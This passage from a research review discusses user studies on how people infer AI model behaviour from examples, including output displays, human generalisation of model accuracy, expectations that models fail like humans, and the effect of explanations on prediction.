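In the first experiment, people saw two sets of outputs from the same prompt, generated at temperatures 0.1 apart, and judged which set was more varied. In the second, they saw 20 outputs from one prompt and answered questions such as which name appeared most often. In the third, they saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt produced a particular name more often, or which had probably produced a given sentence.

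| Experiment | Participants analysed | More accurate display | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set is more varied? | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Details of one set | 26 of 44 | List | 6 points |
| Differences between two sets | 40 of 40 | List | 10 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. The size of the graph's advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 21 points. The first two experiments also excluded people who ran out of time on one of the displays, and in the second experiment this was 41% of participants. Including them could change the results if slow readers struggle more with one display than the other.

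The first experiment's scoring counted the higher-temperature set as the more varied one. Because the temperatures were so close, the lower-temperature set could sometimes be more varied by chance, and a person who judged the outputs shown correctly would then be marked wrong. This would probably make people's judgments with either display look less accurate than they were.

Participants' preferences did not match their accuracy. When asked which display was better for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, they favoured the graph in all three experiments, including the two in which they were more accurate with the list. In the second experiment, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.23 and not statistically significant. The questions about details test more than a sense of the overall range, so participants may have been right that the graph showed the range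 better, but their preference would have been a poor guide to which display helped them answer the questions.

Most participants liked the idea of combining the two displays, but Reif and colleagues did not test the combination. The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure. For 20 varied stories about Seattle, for example, the paths would rarely meet, and the graph would show little except that the stories differ.

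The experiments measure how well people read a sample, which is only part of understanding the model. The outputs on the screen determined most of the correct answers, so a participant could get full marks without learning about the model's rarer behaviour. Reif and colleagues acknowledge that even hundreds of outputs can miss this behaviour.

### What one answer suggests about others

People also use examples to infer what else a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalisation function. It takes one question and the model's response, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer a different question correctly.

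In their survey, a participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in law, mathematics, moral reasoning and other subjects.

For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT to predict which pairs would lead people to change it, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. On new pairs, BERT's predictions had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways that depend on what the questions are about. BERT also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

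These generalisations can make a better model less reliable in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. If a user trusts the first model only with arithmetic and the second with all three subjects, and asks the second equal numbers of questions about each subject, the first will always be right and the second only two-thirds of the time.

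To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight language models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. The score for each question was

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's predicted belief that it will. A larger α makes overconfidence about wrong answers more costly. They then divided the total by its highest possible value. Setting α to 1 represents a user who relies on the model when they think it is at least 50% likely to be right, and setting it to 99 represents one who requires 99% confidence.

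| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. The reverse was true of Alpaca, a much weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

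The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At 99%, the score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 mean that people's predicted confidence in the wrong answers was a little over 60% for every model. GPT-4's mistakes were only slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's. Because of the division, making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score at this setting. The score also doesn't simulate which questions a cautious user would give the model.

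The result still matters for explanation by example because it suggests that people were too confident in both weak and strong models on questions the models got wrong. For instance, after people saw Llama-2 correctly track which positions players held in a football match, they became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. But people saw only one earlier answer before each judgement, so the survey cannot show how much a larger set of examples would help.

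### Expecting a model to fail like a person

Later work suggests one reason for these errors. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for a model too. On the 414 school mathematics problems in their study, ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people averaged 67%. ChatGPT did no worse on the problems that people found hard than on the others.

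In one experiment, 222 participants predicted how a random person would do on a problem, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, predictions of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. So participants relied less on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but they should have ignored it. They also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed a problem that was easy for people, and gained more when it solved one that was hard for people.

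Seeing more examples did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw after each whether the answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems, which would give 72% correct on an equal mix, compared with 66% from using the AI for everything.

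When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a black box. The AI's success rates were the same in both versions, so the presentation affected what people learned from the examples. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

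Examples of failure can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed two groups of current or expecting parents, 905 people in all, some mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the answers shown to each group as equally useless, but one group's answers were closer to what the user had asked. If a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable mistake, but advice on baby food would not.

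Of the parents who saw the reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers are highly useful, and a strange mistake doesn't necessarily mean that mistakes are common. Criticisms are unusual outputs by design, so readers who see them may learn that a strange output is possible and wrongly conclude that the model is bad in general.

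### Feeling that one understands, and predicting correctly

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. People did this with and without GPT-4's written explanation of its first answer. The explanations improved the predictions of both people and two language models that did a similar task. The weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without explanations. The gains also depended strongly on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

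These explanations were in words, and examples might work differently. Results across other studies are also less consistent. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to improve people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on measured understanding.

Some evidence favours examples over other kinds of explanation. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) cites a user study in which people preferred examples to scores for individual features, and understood them better, with images, text and audio. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who used an AI's advice made better decisions with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. But an example can improve someone's decision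 without improving their understanding of the AI, because it can also help them solve the problem without the AI. *Evaluating XAI* compared examples with explicit rules and found that neither enabled people to predict the system's behaviour.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that people like examples and, to a lesser degree, that examples make people feel they understand a system. There is much less evidence that examples help people predict what a system will do. For generative models, the closest test of this is the third experiment by Reif and colleagues, in which people judged which prompt had probably produced a sentence. It compared two ways of displaying outputs, so it doesn't show whether carefully chosen outputs work better than random ones.

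A direct test would not be difficult. One group would see a few prototypes and criticisms from a model, and another would see the same number of randomly chosen outputs. Both groups would estimate how often the model produces certain kinds of output, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the actual frequencies in thousands of new outputs.

The eight slanted zeros illustrate how examples might mislead people. MMD-critic's prototypes slant by 3 and 11 degrees and its criticisms by 0 and 22 degrees. A person who saw only the prototypes would probably say that almost none of the model's zeros slant by more than 15 degrees. A person who treated all four examples as an ordinary sample would say that a quarter do, but the true share is an eighth. Four random outputs could also mislead people, since 59% of the time none of them would slant by more than 15 degrees. To test whether the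 missing frequencies cause these errors, a third group could see the chosen examples along with the share of outputs that each one represents.
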